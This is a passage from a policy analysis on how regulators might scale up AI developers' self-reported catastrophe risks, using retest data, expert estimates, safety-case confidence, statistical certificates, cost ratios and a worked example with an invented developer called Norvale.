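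To turn such counts into a risk of catastrophe, a regulator would have to know what fraction of near misses lead to catastrophe. With ten near misses a year, the yearly risk is about 1 in 100 if that fraction is 1 in 1,000, but 1 in 100,000 if it is 1 in a million. After 100 harmless near misses, the upper bound on the fraction is still 3%. The count also depends on how people run the tests. OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access. If break-ins became rarer as a result, that would not show that its models had become safer.

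Outsiders' ratings are another possible benchmark. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating in all four of its reviews, which would imply an adjustment factor of one, meaning no discount, if METR's ratings were correct. But METR relied on much of the same evidence as Anthropic, and two assessors can both give a rating of "low" even if their underlying estimates differ tenfold.

Disagreement between developers may help show how large the adjustment should be. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the company willing to build the most powerful AI agents fastest is probably also the one that most underestimates the risks. This can happen even if developers are right on average. Suppose five developers independently estimate the same risk, and each has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of three. The lowest estimate will typically be about a quarter of the true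 risk, so if the developer who made it releases first, regulators would need to multiply its figure by about four. If each developer instead had the same chance of being within a factor of nine, they would need to multiply it by about 14. Regulators therefore have reason to expect the first developer to release to be too optimistic, but how optimistic depends on how widely estimates vary.

A regulator could ask experts to estimate the risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) acknowledges that assessors may reach different estimates, and recommends a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their figures over several rounds after learning what the others think. This can bring estimates closer together without making them more accurate. The size of the adjustment also depends on how the regulator combines the estimates. If five experts put a yearly risk at 1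 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, the ordinary average is 1 in 450 and the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000. If the developer reported 1 in 20,000, the regulator would multiply that figure by 44 using the ordinary average, or by 2 using the geometric mean.

### An attempt to derive a factor from retests

The retests that AI Lab Watch collected are the closest thing to a numerical record of error in AI developers' evaluations. In the three retests, a different method raised the score by factors of about 2.4, 4.8 and 20. The geometric mean of these factors (the cube root of their product) is about 6, but that figure alone does not justify multiplying reported risks by six.

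But the cases are cherry-picked, and the three corrections differ in kind. The factor of 4.8 came from counting several attempts instead of one. The factor of 20 came from Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google, who reran tests designed by Meta and raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 100%. That didn't correct a developer's report about its own model. Only the factor of 2.4 compares a developer's score for its own model with an outsider's.

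The factor of 20 also depends on which of Glazunov and Brand's results one uses. All the scores below are for GPT-4 Turbo on the same test.

| Comparison | Lower score | Higher score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score, and at least ten attempts with better tools | 0.05 | 1.00 | 20 |
| Meta's published score, and one attempt with better tools | 0.05 | 0.71 | 14 |
| One attempt with each method, both run by Glazunov and Brand | 0.02 | 0.71 | 36 |
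| Twenty attempts with each method, both run by Glazunov and Brand | 0.20 | 1.00 | 5 |

The average of the three cases ranges from 3.9 to 7.5, depending on which row is used. In another test from the same study, the best score rose only from 0.24 to 0.76. Using that case instead of the first would lower the average to 3.3. Adding cases also changes the average. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) scored 95% on a set of hacking puzzles where earlier researchers had reported 29%. Including this fourth case lowers the average from about 6 to 5.3, or to 4.2 if the 95% is compared with a different earlier result of 72%.

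The ratios also depend on the starting score. A score of 5% can rise twentyfold, but a score of 50% can only double, however badly the developer ran the test. As models approach the maximum score on a test, the ratios shrink towards one, even if developers' judgements about danger are getting worse.

The most serious problem is that a test score isn't a probability of harm. Suppose an attack has five steps and a model completes each one 40% of the time. It completes all five about 1% of the time. If better tools raise its success rate to 80% per step, it completes the attack about 33% of the time, so doubling the score makes success 32 times as likely. But if the model was already capable enough to carry out the attack and only safeguards were stopping an attacker from using it, a higher score might not change the risk at all.

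Developers have the same difficulty when they set danger thresholds. Stelling and colleagues criticised one framework for using a score above 50% on a coding test as a warning sign without showing how the score related to risk.

The retests do support the weaker conclusion in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) that a developer's evaluation is only a lower bound on what its model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which elicitation mattered much more than model version. But leaked test questions can make scores too high, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers don't track or disclose such leaks.

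### Ratings in words, new models and hidden margins

Even a well-founded factor would be hard to apply to developers' verbal ratings. If a regulator took "very low" to mean 1 in 100,000 when the developer meant 1 in 10,000, that tenfold error would be larger than the one a factor of six was meant to correct. The developer should have to state its own number, along with a range. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend defining "unacceptable risk" numerically, for example as more than a given percentage chance of losses above a given sum.

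Models also change faster than a record of errors can build up. Suppose a developer publishes four risk reports a year and a regulator wants 20 before it calculates an average error. That takes five years, and by then few people still use the models described in the first reports. Progress can be uneven as well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking tests. A correction based on earlier models might not suit a model that far ahead.

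A regulator may also add its adjustment on top of a margin the developer has already included. If a developer's best estimate of a risk is 1 in 100,000 but it reports 1 in 20,000 to be careful, a regulator that multiplies the reported figure by ten makes the total adjustment a factor of 50. The regulator could avoid this by requiring developers to report the best estimate and the margin separately, then applying its own factor only to the best estimate.

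### Confidence in a safety case

If a developer makes its claim in a safety case, a regulator could ask how likely the argument is to be sound. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate that probability for part of an argument about cyberattacks. The developer had to show that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days, by detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within the next five and shutting the model down within one more. Counting the assumptions that linked these claims to the evidence, the argument had seven components, all of which had to hold.

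Small doubts add up quickly in such an argument. If it has seven independent components and each is 95% certain, the whole argument is about 70% certain. To be 95% certain of the whole argument, the developer must be about 99.3% certain of each component. With Barrett and colleagues' example probabilities, multiplying gave 20% confidence in the conclusion, while a more cautious method that sums the doubts gave zero. They conclude that such numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument but shouldn't be trusted as absolute values.

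This method also penalises thoroughness. A developer that splits one vague claim into ten precise ones gets a lower score, because each new claim adds a little doubt. If the regulator's discount depended on the score, developers would have a reason to write shorter and vaguer arguments. Separate arguments for the same claim would raise the score if they didn't share a weakness.

If a regulator had a trusted figure for its confidence in a developer's safety argument, it could work out fairly directly how much to multiply the reported risk by. Suppose the developer reports a risk of 1 in 20,000, and the regulator is 95% confident in the argument but thinks the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument failed. The overall risk is 0.95 × 1/20,000 + 0.05 × 1/100, or about 1 in 1,800, which is 11 times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If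 the regulator instead thinks the risk after a failed argument would be 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is only about twice the reported figure. The risk after a failed argument therefore matters most to the calculation, but the regulator would have to guess it, because nobody has data on how dangerous systems are when their safety cases turn out to be wrong.

### Statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box*, by Levy and Perl, proposes replacing such guesses with a certificate. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the limit applies to. The developer then uses a statistical method to show that its system's failure rate is below that limit. The authority makes the value judgement openly and in advance, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the measurement.

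The method slightly alters an input many times, for example by adding glare to a picture of a pedestrian, and each time records the network's confidence in its most likely wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the chance that the network would choose a wrong answer. Researchers can therefore estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in their sample. They repeat this for many pictures and average the results.

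The estimate depends on the bell curve describing extreme cases well, which is hard to check where there are no observations. When language models receive text with typing errors, the values often don't fit a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. In one such case, the method estimated that 94.44% of answers were correct, when the true figure was 94.61%. The gap of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it is 17 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

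The certificate's last step also needs an enormous sample. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The paper's example is a car's emergency braking system with a failure limit of one in a billion. Under the formula, keeping the error to one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> pictures, which would take about 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept and report no certified failure rate for a real car.

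Certificates could still be useful for narrow systems with looser limits. They are much less suitable for catastrophic misuse, because this method excludes deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range. A developer would also need a new certificate after every material update. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies certificates for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Those certificates are also valid only under certain assumptions, which audits don't test, and changing the assumptions can substantially change the results.

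### A safety margin from the costs of mistakes

A regulator can set a safety margin without a record of past errors if it can say how uncertain it is about the risk and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose accepting a system that is over the legal risk limit is 19 times as bad as refusing one that is under it. If *q* is the chance that the system is over the limit, the expected harm is 19*q* from accepting it and 1 − *q* from refusing it, so accepting is better only if *q* is below 1 in 20. The regulator should therefore accept the system if the 95th percentile of its risk estimate, the level it thinks the true risk has only a 5% chance of exceeding, is below the limit.

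In general, if wrongly accepting does *C* times as much harm as wrongly refusing, the right percentile is *C*/(*C* + 1). The table shows the factor this implies for two levels of uncertainty, assuming the reported risk is the middle of the regulator's estimate and the uncertainty is lognormal.

| Cost of wrongly accepting, relative to wrongly refusing | Percentile to use | Factor if the true risk is about two-thirds likely to be within 3.2 times of the estimate | Factor if it is about two-thirds likely to be within 10 times |
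|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 80th | 2.6 | 7 |
| 9 | 90th | 4.4 | 19 |
| 19 | 95th | 6.6 | 44 |
| 99 | 99th | 15 | 212 |

At a cost ratio of 19, the adjustment factor could be 7 or 44, depending on how uncertain the regulator is. A factor of 10 would be right if the regulator thought there was a 5% chance that the true risk was more than ten times the reported one.

The expected cost of wrongly accepting a system is the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the system causes one, because most systems over the limit will never cause one. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $950 billion and an unsafe system has a 1 in 500 chance of causing it. Accepting that system has an expected cost of $1.9 billion. If refusing a safe system costs $100 million in lost benefits, the ratio of the two costs is 19. A regulator that used the full $950 billion would get a ratio of 9,500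 and refuse almost everything.

The percentile rule also treats all systems over the limit as equally bad, though one at a hundred times the limit is much worse than one slightly above it. A regulator that wants to minimise expected harm should use the average of its risk estimate instead. In the table's two cases, the average is about 2 times and 14 times the middle value, respectively.

The same reasoning applies to how much testing is enough. In an example by Kaur, wrongly approving a model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying it, and the regulator initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Tests then have to raise the odds that the model is safe by a factor of 100 to justify approval. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 prompts and a safe one does so half as often, 915 prompts with no harmful answers are enough. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000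 and the safe rate is still half that, 92,097 such prompts are needed.

### A worked design

Norvale, an invented developer, wants to release a model. The limit is a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and Norvale's best estimate, with no safety margin added, is 1 in 40,000. The regulator has chosen a cost ratio of 19. After hearing from experts, it judges that an unreviewed system has a 5% chance of being more than ten times as risky as its developer reports. It therefore starts by multiplying Norvale's estimate by ten, and reduces that factor when outside reviewers verify certain evidence.

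| Evidence that reviewers have verified so far | Factor | Norvale's adjusted risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 in 4,000 | Fails |
| Logs show that the safety filters cover every platform where the model runs | 7 | 1 in 5,700 | Fails |
| Reviewers also retest the model with their own tools and find no new dangerous ability | 5 | 1 in 8,000 | Fails |
| Two expert teams also try to get past the safeguards and fail | 3 | 1 in 13,300 | Passes |

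The factor never falls below 3, because none of this evidence covers dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

Four months after release, Norvale discovers that its filters were off on a platform for contractors, and tells the regulator within a week. The first piece of evidence was wrong, so the three-point reduction it earned lapses. The factor rises to 6 and the adjusted risk to 1 in 6,700, which is over the limit. Norvale has to restrict access until reviewers confirm that the filters work everywhere. It may also have to raise its own estimate, which assumed working filters. If Norvale had hidden the problem, the regulator would have doubled the factor to 12. The doubling penalizes concealment, so that developers don't lose more by reporting a mistake than by hiding it.

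All reductions expire after six months, or sooner if Norvale changes the model substantially. The starting factor expires after two years unless the regulator publishes reasons for keeping it.

Every number in this design involves a judgement:

| Number | What the regulator has to judge |
|---|---|
| Limit of 1 in 10,000 | How much risk the public should have to accept |
| Cost ratio of 19 | How the harm from unsafe systems compares with the lost benefits of safe ones |
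| Starting factor of 10 | How far wrong an unreviewed estimate could plausibly be |
| Reductions of 3, 2 and 2 | How much uncertainty each kind of evidence removes |
| Minimum of 3 | How likely it is that everyone has overlooked a danger |
| Doubling for concealment | How strong the deterrent has to be |
| Six months and two years | How quickly models, attackers and testing methods change |

Reasonable changes to these numbers would change the decision. If the minimum were 5, Norvale would fail even after supplying all the evidence. If the starting factor were 8 and the minimum stayed the same, it would pass before either expert team had tried to break its safeguards.

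Backtesting developers' forecasts of frequent events could gradually replace some of these judgements with data. If developers kept predicting that 20 in 100,000 attacks would get past their filters, and reviewers kept finding 60, regulators would have good reason to triple that forecast. This would not justify tripling the estimated risk of catastrophe, because the chance that a successful attack leads to a catastrophe would still be unknown.
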